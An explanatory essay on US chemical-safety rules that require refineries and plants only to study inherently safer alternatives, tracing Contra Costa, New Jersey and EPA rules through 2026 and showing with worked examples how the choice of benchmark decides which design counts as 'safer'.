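# Why rules that require only a study of safer alternatives change little, and what this means for AI rules

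## What the rules ask for and how a study of safer alternatives is done

An analysis-only mandate requires a firm to study safer alternatives and record the result, but not to adopt any of them. The clearest examples come from chemical safety in the United States. Since 1999, a Californian county, the state of New Jersey and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have written rules that require refineries and chemical plants to look for ways to run with less of a toxic or explosive substance on site. Most of these rules let the operator, the firm that runs the plant, finish the study and change nothing. Regulators, companies and campaigners disagree about whether the studies make any difference, and EPA reversed its position in 2019 and again in 2024, then proposed another reversal in 2026. Several rules for artificial intelligence take the same approach. The developer assesses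 the danger, records what it considered, and largely decides for itself what to do about it.

### Hazard, risk and the four kinds of measure

Chemical engineers separate hazard from risk. A hazard is the capacity of a substance or process to do harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For example, a plant might make bleach by feeding chlorine into caustic soda, and keep six railcars of liquid chlorine on a siding so that production never stops. Chlorine is a poisonous gas at ordinary temperature and pressure, so a torn hose could send a cloud over the nearest houses. The hazard is the chlorine in the railcars. The risk also depends on the state of the hoses, the wind and how many people live downwind. An operator can therefore lower the risk a good deal without changing the hazard, and much of ordinary safety engineering does this.

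EPA's rules sort safety measures into four kinds and rank them. The current text is in *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Inherently safer technology or design ranks first and changes the process so that there is less to go wrong or less to escape. Passive measures rank second and are design features that work without any human, mechanical or other energy input, such as dikes, berms and blast walls. Active measures, such as alarms and gas sensors, rank third and need such input to detect a problem and respond to it. Procedural measures rank last and are policies, operating procedures, training and emergency response. At the bleach plant, a sealed building around the siding would be passive, a chlorine detector that shuts a valve would be active, and a checklist for the worker who connects the hose would be procedural.

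The ranking follows from the difference between hazard and risk. Inherent safety "focuses on eliminating or reducing the hazards", according to the definition that Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Analysis* (2024) takes from the industry's standard handbook. The building, the detector and the checklist are add-on safeguards, which leave six railcars of chlorine on the siding and are meant to keep it contained. If the building leaks, the detector fails or the worker skips a step, the town is still exposed to the whole stock. Kern County Public Health's *Inherently Safer Practices* contrasts conventional accident prevention, which has often relied wholly on control systems, interlocks and alarms, with inherently safer practice, which relies on chemistry and physics. Safeguards are still useful, and EPA allows an operator to combine different kinds of measures to reach the reduction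 in risk it wants.

Engineers usually look for inherently safer designs by way of four strategies, and EPA builds its legal definition out of them.

- **Minimize** means using or holding less of the dangerous substance. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, describes the everyday version: order smaller shipments and keep only the stock that safe and efficient operation needs. The bleach plant might keep two railcars instead of six. Where a smaller stock is not feasible, OSHA suggests spreading it over several places so that a release in one does not set off another, which limits the size of a single accident but leaves the same tonnage on the site.
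- **Substitute** means replacing the substance with a less hazardous one. The plant could give up delivered chlorine altogether and make a weaker bleach from salt, water and electricity.
- **Moderate** means using the substance under milder conditions. Chlorine that the operator stores cold sits at lower pressure, and a leak boils off more slowly.
- **Simplify** means designing out opportunities for error. With fewer hoses and valves between railcar and reactor, there are fewer joints to fail and fewer to connect wrongly.

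The strategies differ greatly in cost and in how much they disrupt operations. A company can remove a few valves during a maintenance shutdown, but making bleach from salt means building a new plant, paying a large electricity bill and perhaps finding different customers. A study of safer alternatives has to cover both kinds of change, but a superficial study can easily consider only small ones such as removing valves.

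### The study, step by step

The operator begins by choosing the process. Federal rules apply to a "covered process", one that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance, and interconnected vessels count as a single process. At the bleach plant, the connected railcar, piping and reactor would therefore go into one study. Operators also have an incentive to cut their stock below the threshold, because doing so takes the process out of the rules entirely. The study is normally part of the process hazard analysis, the periodic team review in which a plant lists what can go wrong and what safeguards exist. Teams use recognized methods such as the hazard and operability study, in which they go through the process section by section and ask what would follow if a flow stopped, reversed or ran too hot. EPA's current text in the eCFR requires the team that studies safer alternatives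 to include people with expertise in the process and at least one person who works in it.

The team then lists alternatives, usually with the help of a checklist. Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Checklist* (2024) adapts one from the second edition of the industry handbook. Each row names a design alternative, and the team notes whether it applies and what opportunity it offers. When county staff audit the plant, they review how it arrived at its checklist. Some of the questions involve parties outside the plant. According to the checklist, changing how hazardous materials are transported may require the operator to renegotiate contracts with its shippers. The bleach plant would face this problem if it wanted fewer railcars on the siding at a time.

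The team then compares the alternatives, asking how much of the original hazard each one leaves and what new hazards it creates. Two railcars hold a third of the chlorine that six do, but the plant will run out sooner, and workers may have to connect and disconnect hoses in more of a hurry. Making bleach from salt removes the railcars but produces hydrogen, which is flammable. This step requires judgment because the team has to weigh different kinds of danger against one another and decide what to hold constant.

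The team also judges whether each alternative is feasible (EPA's term is "practicable"), considering technical, economic and legal factors. It records its conclusions and, depending on the rule, its reasons. The federal rule requires certain operators to send EPA a description of any inherently safer technology they have put in place, and operators must keep every process hazard analysis for the life of the process. At least every five years, a team updates the analysis and repeats the search for alternatives, so an idea once rejected as too expensive may be judged differently.

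The operator carries out every one of these steps. It picks the team and the checklist, compares the options and decides whether they are feasible. This is sensible, since nobody else knows the plant as well, but it also means that the study's legal force depends almost entirely on what the rule requires once the study is finished.

### Five degrees of duty

Suppose the team at the bleach plant proposes the switch to salt and management does not want it. What management must do next depends on the wording of the law. If the law says only that the operator must *consider* safer alternatives, management complies as long as the idea came up. A duty to *analyse* requires a documented study, which management can then file away. A duty to *analyse and justify refusal* also requires written reasons for saying no. These three are analysis-only mandates, because the plant can keep using chlorine whatever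 the study finds. Under a duty to *adopt if feasible*, management must switch unless it can defend a finding that the switch is not feasible. A duty to *adopt at least one measure* rules out doing nothing but leaves the choice of measure largely open.

| Duty | What the operator owes | US rules at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | Attention to the idea | Contra Costa County 1999 |
| Analyse | A documented study | EPA 2024, for refining and chemical processes generally; EPA's 2026 proposal, for new processes only |
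| Analyse and justify refusal | A study, with reasons for rejecting alternatives | Contra Costa County 2000; New Jersey 2005 and 2008; EPA 2017, in a weak form |
| Adopt if feasible | The safer process, unless it is not feasible | Contra Costa County 2014, by the county's stated intent |
| Adopt at least one measure | Some change, of a kind the operator mostly chooses | EPA 2024, for a riskier subset |

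The rows are only roughly in order of strictness. "Adopt if feasible" targets the hazard itself, but an operator need not act if the change isn't feasible. "Adopt at least one measure" is harder to avoid, but an operator can satisfy it by building a wall, which leaves the hazard in place.

### Contra Costa County and New Jersey

Contra Costa County, a refining district on San Francisco Bay, was the first to adopt such a rule, after a series of accidents. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems*, a paper on the county's experience, reports that six people died in three of them and that more than 20,000 sought medical attention after another release. The Board of Supervisors passed its Industrial Safety Ordinance on December 15, 1998, and it took effect the following month. The ordinance covers only six facilities at present, according to Contra Costa Health's *Industrial Safety Ordinance*, and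 an identical city ordinance covers a seventh, the Chevron refinery in Richmond.

Accounts differ on what the original ordinance required. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems* describes a requirement that plants "consider" inherently safer systems. *Regulating Inherent Safety*, another conference paper on the ordinance, describes the county as the first US jurisdiction to make plants carry out inherent safety reviews and "make changes based on these reviews". The second duty is much stronger, and the later amendments suggest that the county found the weaker one inadequate. According to Contra Costa Health's (2024) history of the ordinance, the supervisors added a requirement in 2000 to document, in sufficient detail, why an inherently safer system was impractical. They also asked for the evidence and reasons behind any recommendation from a process hazard analysis that a plant had not carried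 out.

The 2014 amendment followed recommendations from the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents. It requires an inherently safer systems analysis of each existing covered process every five years. It also requires one when a plant designs a new process, a hazard analysis produces recommendations, the operator plans a major change, or an accident investigation recommends a major change that bears on the risk of a serious release. According to the county, plants had already been doing several of these analyses, including the five-yearly review of existing processes, since the county revised its guidance in November 2002.

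It is therefore debatable whether Contra Costa requires only an analysis. In its 2011 guidance, Contra Costa Health described the purpose of the requirements as "the highest level of reliable hazard reduction to the greatest extent feasible", and the 2024 edition repeats the phrase. Taken literally, this obliges operators to adopt safer alternatives where feasible. In practice, the strength of that duty depends on how hard the county presses operators who report that an alternative is not feasible.

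New Jersey acted later and required less. In 2005 the state ordered chemical plants covered by its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act to review whether they could use inherently safer technology, as a security measure against terrorist attacks on chemical stocks. A 2008 rule extended the review to all facilities under the act and required operators to explain in writing why they judged an alternative infeasible. They did not have to adopt the alternatives they judged feasible. Santo, Rose and colleagues, engineers at a safety consultancy, name Contra Costa and New Jersey among several American jurisdictions that require such reviews. They write that the reviews remain good industry practice elsewhere.

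### The federal rules from 2017 to 2026

In 1995, while drafting its first accident prevention rules under the Clean Air Act, EPA invited comments on requiring inherently safer technology but did not include the requirement. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a pending proposal, quotes the reasoning at the time, which was that costly analyses of such technology were "probably best conducted during the design of new processes". A 2013 executive order on the safety and security of chemical facilities reopened the question.

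The result was EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017), a rule dated January 13, 2017. It added a safer technology and alternatives analysis (STAA) to the process hazard analysis for some processes in Program 3, the tier of plants with the most demanding safety obligations. Paper mills, chemical manufacturers, and refineries and other petroleum and coal works had to evaluate and document whether any inherently safer technology they identified was practicable. The rule did not require them to act on what they found, so the bleach plant could have documented that switching to salt was entirely practicable and still kept all six railcars.

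Key provisions of the 2017 rule were on hold almost from the start, and most never took effect, according to EPA's web page on the later rule, *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. In December 2019, EPA rescinded the STAA requirement for all facilities, arguing from accident records that it would probably not reduce accidents nationally.

In August 2022, under a new administration, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2022) proposed a second version and gave hydrogen fluoride, a refinery chemical, its own heading. The final text, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), appeared on March 11, 2024. It is the current rule and has two layers.

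The broad layer covers Program 3 processes in petroleum and coal products manufacturing and in chemical manufacturing. Operators must consider and document safer measures in the order of preference already described, from inherent to procedural, but this layer does not require them to adopt any.

The narrow layer covers the processes that EPA regarded as riskier in the same two industries. A process qualifies if the plant is within one mile of another plant with a covered process in these industries, if it is a refinery unit that uses hydrofluoric acid for alkylation (a step in making high-octane petrol), or if the plant has had a reportable accident since its last process hazard analysis. EPA counted 662 facilities with such processes in 2023, out of 11,510 registered under the whole programme. Their operators must assess whether the inherently safer designs they considered are practicable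 and document their methods. They must then put in place at least one passive measure, an inherently safer design, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces risk at least as much as a passive measure would.

Under the text in eCFR, if the team identifies no practicable passive measure and the operator adopts no inherently safer design, the operator must implement at least one active measure. If no active measure is practicable either, it must implement a procedural one. An operator that skips a passive or an active measure must show, to the satisfaction of the responsible agency, that the measure is not practicable, and it may not base that claim solely on lost profits or higher costs.

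This is the strictest of the federal rules, but it still does not require anyone to remove a hazard. The burden of proof before the agency applies to passive and active measures. For an inherently safer design, the operator has to document whether it is practicable, and may then choose a passive measure instead. If the bleach plant stood half a mile from a refinery, its owner could meet the duty to adopt a measure with the sealed building and leave the railcars where they are. As a last resort, a plant with no practicable hardware could comply with a checklist.

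Operators have until May 10, 2027 to comply with both layers. EPA withdrew the 2017 duty before its compliance date, so no American plant has yet had to complete a study of safer alternatives under a general federal rule. Any evidence on how such mandates work in the United States therefore comes from the county and the state.

The 2024 duties may never bind anyone either. On February 24, 2026, EPA proposed to remove the duty to adopt a measure and the practicability assessment, and to stop requiring the basic analysis for existing processes. New Program 3 processes in any industry would still need an analysis at the design stage, but "new" would mean a process that starts operating three years or more after the final rule takes effect. The existing bleach plant would therefore need no study, while a competitor building a new one would have to do a study but could then choose any design.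 EPA also wants to collect data on what designers considered, what they rejected and why, because it considers the current evidence too limited to judge such studies.

EPA also asked for comments on options stricter and weaker than its main plan. One would keep a duty to adopt for processes at "heightened risk", for example at plants where an accident had injured people off the site or inspectors had found several serious violations. Another would drop even the analysis for new processes and require Program 3 plants only to consider passive, active and procedural measures, which would remove inherent safety from the list.

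*EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that EPA extended the comment period to May 11, 2026. The public sent in about 31,000 comments. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule late in the year and advised plants to keep complying with the existing rule until then. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a campaign page from the environmental law group Earthjustice dated September 24, still described the rollback as a proposal. EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the 2024 rule remains in effect, and its deadline is five months away.

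### Why lawmakers stopped at analysis

Regulators' most common reason for not requiring companies to adopt safer alternatives is that plants differ. Two factories that hold the same chemical may use it for different products, at different scales, with different neighbours. A substitution that suits one may be useless or dangerous in the other. EPA argues in the 2026 proposal that any major redesign can bring in hazards that the team does not recognize at the time of the study, and that owners and operators are "in the best position" to decide whether and when to change. This argument carries weight against a rule that names a technology, but it is weaker against a rule like that of 2024, which let operators choose the measure but required them to choose at least one.

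The age of a plant also matters, because an engineer designing a new one can choose a safer chemistry at little extra cost, while the owner of a working plant has to remove existing equipment. EPA uses this point to support its proposal to keep the analysis requirement only for new processes, and it cites the National Research Council, which wrote in 2012 that the best opportunity comes in the early phases of design. But EPA concedes that many options remain practicable later, and Kern County tells operators in its guidance that they can make a process inherently safer at any time in its life. A rule limited to new processes would also exclude the plants that communities live beside now.

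Regulators know less about each process than the people who run it. An inspector who ordered the bleach plant to switch to salt would be responsible for the hydrogen, the power supply and the quality of the product. A required study has the people who know the process examine the options, without making the government responsible for what they conclude. Also, if every option on the list might become an obligation, a prudent team will keep the list short. EPA raises a similar concern about hydrofluoric acid in the 2026 proposal, warning that the 2024 duties might lead refiners to limit their consideration of costlier alternatives that would prevent more accidents. It gives no example, though the incentive is clear.

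Politics also favours rules that require only a study, because they give opponents less to fight over. The findings in Contra Costa County's 1998 ordinance state that the success of a safety programme depends on the cooperation of the chemical plants and refineries, and a county with a handful of large employers had reason to seek that cooperation. At the federal level, six trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, asked an appeals court to review the new federal rule on May 10, 2024, the day it took effect (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Petition for Review*, 2024). The petition is directed at the whole rule, so it does not prove that the duty to adopt was the main grievance.

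By then EPA had decided that the compromise was not good enough for the riskiest plants. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, the agency reasoned in 2024 that companies give too much weight to initial costs, that this is a market failure, and that it may be unreasonable to let companies decide whether to adopt any measure at all. Two years later EPA wrote that a practicability assessment with no duty to act on it was a burdensome paperwork requirement that probably would not improve safety. Both times EPA held that analysis alone does little at an existing plant, but in 2024 it took this as a reason to require a measure, and in 2026 as a reason to stop requiring the analysis.

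## Choosing what "safer" is measured against

A process can be called inherently safer only in comparison with another one. The team at the bleach plant has to decide which alternative process to compare, which danger to consider, and whom that danger threatens. It also has to decide whether to include the risks of transporting chlorine or only those at the plant. Most analysis-only mandates leave these choices, which make up the benchmark, largely to the operator. Two careful teams can therefore study the same plant and reach opposite results, and a team that would rather change nothing can look for a benchmark that favours the existing plant.

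### What a comparison has to name

The US Department of Homeland Security was worried that terrorists might release stored chemicals, so it asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) for a technical definition of inherently safer technology. CCPS is part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and publishes the industry handbook. It reviewed the literature and held a series of workshops with process safety experts, according to the executive summary reprinted in *Formal Definition of IST* (2010), a post on a chemical security blog.

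The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) states that a technology "can only be described as inherently safer when compared to a different technology", and that the comparison has to describe the hazard or set of hazards, their location and the people they might affect. CCPS adds that an option may be safer for some hazards and less safe for others. Decision-makers must consider the whole life cycle, the full range of hazards, and the chance that a change will transfer risk from one population to another. EPA calls such trade-offs "risk shifting".

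By this standard, "making bleach from salt is inherently safer" is an incomplete claim. A complete one might be that, compared with keeping six railcars of chlorine on this siding, making bleach from salt removes the danger of a toxic cloud to people living within two miles. An inspector can check that claim, but it leaves open whether the hydrogen from the new process endangers workers more than the chlorine did. Chemical Processing's *A New Spin on Safety* uses a rotary lawn mower as an everyday example of something with several hazards. An electric mower eliminates the flammable petrol but adds a cable that the user could cut through.

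CCPS did not expect its definition to end the political argument. *IST Definition* (2010), a later post on the same blog, reports that CCPS cautioned that it had condensed a very complex technical philosophy for a broad audience. The post's author thought the text would give neither side political cover. Either side can use the definition. An opponent of regulation can cite it to argue that no official could ever say which process is safer, and a supporter can answer that a rule can require a comparison with its terms spelled out.

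### One tank or many cylinders

Suppose a waterworks disinfects its water with 180 tons of chlorine a year. It keeps the chlorine in one 90-ton tank, which workers fill from railcars twice a year. The waterworks considers switching to one-ton cylinders, which would require workers to connect 180 cylinders a year.

The following figures are invented. The tank has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing its whole contents, which would hurt 500 neighbours. Each cylinder has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing its contents, which would hurt 10 neighbours. With either system, each connection a worker makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a small leak that hurts that worker. Multiplying each chance by the number of people hurt gives the expected harm.

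| | One 90-ton tank | One-ton cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| People hurt in the worst single release | 500 | 10 |
| Expected injuries a year to neighbours | 0.005 | 0.0018 |
| Connections a year | 2 | 180 |
| Expected injuries a year to workers | 0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Expected injuries a year in all | 0.0052 | 0.0198 |

The cylinders are fifty times better than the tank when the team compares their worst releases. The tank is almost four times better on total expected harm, with one injury expected about every 190 years rather than about every 50. If the team counts only harm to neighbours, the cylinders are better on expected harm too, because nearly all the extra injuries fall on the workers who connect them. A team could defend any of these benchmarks, and a rule that requires only a study of "safer" alternatives does not specify which to use.

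There is a good argument for giving the worst release special weight. The National Research Council points out that a smaller stock can put an absolute upper limit on what escapes, even if everything leaks in the worst possible weather. Safeguards make a disaster less likely but don't reduce its size. The limit on a one-ton cylinder holds even if the probability estimates are wrong, while the tank's advantage in the table depends on the figure of 1 in 100,000 being right.

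Figures of that kind tend to be too low. Analysts usually build them from a model of which devices would have to fail together. According to the National Research Council, many of these models leave out human error, and many treat failures as independent. But a single earthquake can break a pipe, its secondary containment and the water curtain meant to catch the gas, and one careless maintenance worker can neglect several devices. At the waterworks, if the true chance of losing the tank were 1 in 25,000, four times the estimate, the total expected harm from the tank would rise to 0.0202 injuries a year. The cylinders would then be slightly better on that measure too, although the workers would still be safer with the tank.

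Underestimating the probability of an accident does little harm when a team compares two similar designs. If both estimates are too low by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. But when one design depends on many safeguards and the other has little hazard to contain, the errors don't cancel, and the design with the safeguards looks safer than it is. The National Research Council cannot say how large the error usually is, but it reads accident investigations as evidence that companies may be choosing conventional safeguards where an inherently safer process would give much more safety at reasonable cost.

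Expected harm is still a valid measure. Workers who breathe chlorine from a leaking connection are hurt just as neighbours are, and small leaks happen often enough for a plant to count them instead of guessing. People disagree partly because of their different positions. According to the National Research Council, community groups often care about the worst accident and have little interest in its estimated probability, while plant staff point to the low probability and see little reason to pay much more for what they consider marginally greater safety.

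The calculation also covers only the plant's site, so it includes the benefit of a smaller tank but not the risk of the extra deliveries the tank may require. In the National Research Council's own example, a plant that installs a smaller tank may have to switch from railcars to trucks. A railcar holds roughly ten times as much as a truck, so the plant needs many more deliveries. Depending on the route, the total risk may rise. Roads have no gas detectors, and the public crew that responds to a spill probably knows less about the chemical than the plant's own staff, who handle only a few chemicals.

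Operators can fairly raise this objection against a rule that rewards small stocks. The objection is much weaker against replacing chlorine altogether, because the chlorine deliveries then stop too. The team would still have to check the deliveries of the replacement.

### Ammonia and its substitutes

Many food plants chill their products with ammonia, a toxic gas that New Jersey regulates as an extraordinarily hazardous substance. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) covers reviews that sixteen such plants submitted between 2016 and mid-2021. Several would not switch to hydrochlorofluorocarbons or hydrofluorocarbons because these can damage the ozone layer, warm the climate, or both. Some considered and rejected carbon dioxide, alone or in a cascade system with ammonia, citing the high cost of replacing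 the whole refrigeration system and new hazards such as higher operating pressures and a greater risk of asphyxiation.

Each of these reasons concerns a different danger and different people. An ammonia leak can injure workers and close neighbours within minutes. A leak of hydrofluorocarbons adds a little to warming that affects everyone. Carbon dioxide at high pressure mainly threatens people inside the building. Someone living next to the plant would probably be safer with either substitute, while a refrigeration mechanic or a climate official might prefer ammonia.

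The plants' objections are reasonable, and a regulator that ignored them would be making the mistake CCPS warned about. But comparing the substitutes with ammonia requires more than a list of new hazards. It also requires estimates of how many people an ammonia leak could reach, how likely that is, and how both figures would change with a substitute. The state's summary gives no such numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether the substitutes were nearly as dangerous as the ammonia or whether each plant stopped its analysis once it had found something wrong with them.

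Some waterworks in New Jersey treat water with ozone, which the state regulates as extraordinarily hazardous. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection still considers ozone an inherently safer technology, because the plant makes it on site and uses it up continuously. That makes sense if the alternative is a stock of chlorine, but an ozone generator might be more hazardous than ultraviolet light.

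### Scoring a process

Engineers have tried to make such comparisons less dependent on judgment by giving each process a score. In a typical index, a process gets penalty points for properties of its chemicals, such as flammability, explosiveness and toxicity, and for features of the process itself, such as temperature, pressure and the amount of material in the equipment. The analyst scores each step and adds up the points, and the process with the lowest total is supposed to be the safest.

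Researchers often test these indices on methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass, because manufacturers can make it by six quite different routes. In *Enhancement of Inherent Safety in Chemical Industry*, Kidam, Hassim and Hurme compared the rankings from four indices with those of a panel of eight well-known experts. The panel included Trevor Kletz, the engineer who first set out the idea of inherent safety in the 1970s. Three of the indices were designed for inherent safety: the Prototype Index of Inherent Safety (PIIS), the Inherent Safety Index (ISI) and i-Safe. The fourth, the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, is the most widely used in the chemical industry. In the table, 1 is the safest route, and an equals sign marks a tie.

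| Route | Dow | PIIS | ISI | i-Safe | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 4 | 1 | 1= | 1 | 1 |
| Isobutylene | 2 | 2 | 1= | 3 | 2 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Propylene | 3 | 4 | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 5 | 5 | 4= | 5 | 4 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All the methods rank the acetone cyanohydrin route last, so the ranking does not depend entirely on the benchmark. But they disagree about which route is best. The experts rank the tertiary butyl alcohol route first, while the Dow index ranks it only fourth, mainly because the index penalizes a large inventory much more heavily than the other methods do. The index also multiplies factors where the others add them, and it gives toxicity less weight than fire and explosion.

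Even the agreement that the acetone cyanohydrin route ranks last depends partly on how the scores are combined. Kidam and colleagues add up the scores of each route's steps, and this route has six steps while the tertiary butyl alcohol route has three. On the Dow index, the totals are 2,355 and 1,428 points. Dividing by the number of steps gives about 393 and 476, which moves acetone cyanohydrin up to third place and tertiary butyl alcohol down to last. Adding is easy to defend, since every extra step is another place where something can go wrong, but it is still a choice made by the index's designer. An operator who picks an index adopts that choice, perhaps without noticing.

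The scores are least reliable for the comparisons that owners of existing plants usually make. For whole routes, Kidam and colleagues found that the ISI scores accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the experts' scores, and the Dow scores for 74 percent. For single steps within a route, the ISI scores accounted for 62 percent and the Dow scores for 1 percent. The owner of a working plant usually considers whether to change one step or one piece of equipment, and rarely considers a completely new chemical route.

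The other case study shows how one improvement can create a new danger. A producer of hydrogen peroxide can replace a large reactor with a tubular one and cut the volume from 160 cubic metres to 7. The smaller reactor runs on pure oxygen instead of air and at more than twice the pressure. The Dow score fell by 27 percent and the ISI score by 14 percent, while the PIIS score did not change because its inventory scale is too coarse. But the faster flow produced a fine mist in the separator downstream, along with unreacted oxygen, which created a risk of explosion. A study of the reactor alone would have shown a large gain in safety but not this risk. Changing the separator to remove the mist cut the separator's Dow score by 79 percent.

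Later indices have not removed the disagreement. The index in *Development of an inherent system safety index (ISSI)* (Sultana and Haugen, 2021) adds penalties for complexity and for dangerous combinations of conditions, such as a material held hot enough to ignite by itself. It ranks the methyl propionate route fifth of six, while the Dow index ranks it first. Sultana and Haugen also collected rankings from other published methods. In three of these, propylene is the worst route and acetone cyanohydrin moves up to fifth. In another, acetone cyanohydrin is fourth. Sultana and Haugen attribute such differences to each method's perspective, procedure and parameters. They also criticize older indices for subjective weights and for scores that jump when a temperature or pressure crosses from one band to the next.

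The differences widen when the benchmark includes people's health over many years. Safety indices usually rate what would happen if the equipment lost all its contents at once. Many health indices instead rate normal operation, including the small leaks from valves and joints that workers breathe every day. In *Inherent EHS Considerations in Process Development*, Hassim, Grönlund and Hurme found that scores on the three safety indices accounted for at most 30 percent of the variation in a health index based on those small leaks and legal exposure limits. But they concluded that a single index could stand in for safety, general health hazards and environmental toxicity when choosing among whole routes for making methyl methacrylate, provided that someone assessed the small leaks separately.

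A National Research Council committee faced a harder case at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, which made pesticides from methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984. The committee had to compare ways of making the gas and the pesticides, and to compare its analysis with the inherent safety assessments of Bayer and earlier owners. It found many scoring tools but no consensus on how to measure inherent safety, and industry had hardly used most of the tools. Many of them combined fire, explosion, poisoning and other hazards into one number without explaining the weights, which made the number hard to use properly.

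The National Research Council therefore treats inherent safety as a design philosophy that helps a company consider the full range of options. An assessment often won't produce a clear and feasible way forward, because a change may reduce one hazard but increase another, or move risk from a community with a well-equipped emergency service to one without. The company needs to weigh the results alongside cost, product quality and the community's views. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to reduce danger, but it is less help to a regulator, who has to decide whether a company that studied its options and changed nothing has done enough.

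### How a loose benchmark favours the existing plant

An operator can get a comfortable result without falsifying anything by treating the existing plant as the standard. It then counts every new danger against an alternative, while treating the six railcars of chlorine as normal. The operator also knows its present hazards well and the new ones only on paper. EPA's point that a redesign can bring unforeseen hazards is true of any change at any plant, so on its own it would rule out every change.

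Under Contra Costa's 2024 guidance, an operator that rejects an inherently safer system because it would create more risk must document how severe and how likely an accident would be with and without the system. If a rough ranking shows the same level of risk for both, the operator should do a numerical analysis. But Contra Costa Health lets the operator compare the proposed system with "existing or modified conditions". The bleach plant could therefore add a sealed building around its siding and then compare the salt process with the improved siding, rather than with the siding as it was.

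Engineers can defend comparing options with their safeguards counted. According to AIChE's *IST Trade-Offs* (2010), a conference abstract, good safeguards can reduce the risk of a more hazardous option to or below that of the inherently safer one, though at greater cost and with more oversight. It would be strange to forbid this comparison if the aim is to reduce risk. But the comparison depends on estimates of safeguard failure that the National Research Council considers too low, and the plant with the most safeguards on paper benefits most from that error.

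An operator can also count any improvement as a safer alternative. Each June, Contra Costa Health asks plants to describe the inherently safer systems they have put in place over the past year, for an annual report to the county supervisors. Only inherent and passive measures qualify for a new process, but active and procedural measures also qualify for an existing process where a major accident could reasonably occur. The bleach plant could therefore report a better checklist for connecting hoses as an inherently safer system, the same label it would use for a switch to salt.

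This fits badly with the rest of the document. Contra Costa Health defines an inherently safer system as one that modifies the process "rather than adding external layers of protection", and it expects the study of an existing process to cover the inherent and passive levels. New Jersey's practice is similar. Plants there reported measures such as leak detectors, remote alarms, backup power and uniform pipe labels as inherently safer technology. These may be worth having, but they don't remove the ammonia or chlorine.

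There are two decent replies. The first is that Contra Costa requires each entry to name the level of the measure and the strategy behind it, so readers can separate checklists from substitutions. The second is that some hazards cannot be removed. An article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives the example of gasoline, which is hard to imagine making without a danger of fire. An engineer who cannot make the product less flammable can still hold less of it and choose inherently safer equipment and procedures. CCPS's definition also includes designing a process to reduce human error, which arguably covers a pipe label. The boundaries between the levels are also blurred. As the National Research Council notes, some engineers call a reactor inherently safer if it is strong enough to hold a runaway reaction, while others call it passive because the pressure is still there.

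These replies justify reporting small measures, but not giving them the same name as large ones. The number of inherently safer systems a plant has installed does not, alone, show whether the plant holds any less chlorine.

The benchmark also depends on which accidents the team has to consider. For an existing process, Contra Costa Health requires a study only where a major accident "could reasonably occur", which it defines by severity and history. The least severe kinds of major accident clearly qualify only if one has already happened in that process unit. Accidents that could kill qualify if one has happened anywhere in the industry or could happen in the unit's lifetime. If a fatal accident has never happened in the industry and seems remote, the team discusses whether a study is warranted. This keeps reviews manageable, but it leaves the team to decide whether to study some of the rarest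 and worst releases, where a smaller stock would help most.

### Whether a rule can fix the comparison

In the 2026 proposal, EPA argues that "safer" is relative and uses this to oppose requiring existing plants to assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable. It says the result of an assessment depends heavily on the risk under study, such as a technical failure, a natural disaster, human error or a deliberate attack. The same process may yield different and "perhaps contradictory" results for each. A solution practicable for one risk may increase another or do little for overall safety. EPA concludes that operators would not know how to assess practicability, and that the need to weigh such trade-offs "lacks clarity for compliance".

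At the waterworks, someone planning an attack would choose the largest release available, so the cylinders are clearly better against sabotage, and the accident probabilities in the table hardly matter. The tank is better against a worker's mistake with a connection. Two teams that each examined only one of these risks could both do their work well and still make opposite recommendations.

But the conflict exists whether or not anyone studies it. A waterworks that keeps its tank has already accepted a larger worst-case release in exchange for fewer connections, perhaps without deciding to. EPA's stronger point is that an operator cannot know whether it has complied with the law if the rule doesn't state the benchmark for compliance. The obvious remedy is to state the benchmark in the rule.

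The federal programme already requires plants to analyse a worst-case release, and a rule could require teams to run each serious alternative through the same calculation. The National Research Council describes how this works with an older EPA method for estimating the vulnerable zone, the area around a plant that a release could endanger. Substitution shrinks the zone because the new chemical is less toxic, minimization because there is less to escape, and moderation because the chemical escapes at a lower temperature and pressure. Labelling a pipe does not change the zone. The team could then report how many people live in the zone now and how many would after each change, and an inspector could repeat the calculation.

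If a rule fixes a single measure, operators will design for it. The waterworks would buy the cylinders if it were judged only by the vulnerable zone, and its workers and the people along the delivery route would bear the extra risk. A rule could therefore require several results, such as the worst release for neighbours, the expected injuries to workers, and the number and route of deliveries. These results would sometimes conflict, as EPA says. At present the operator can file only the comparison that comes out well. Under this rule it could still choose, but it would have to state in writing whose risk it had lowered and whose it had raised.

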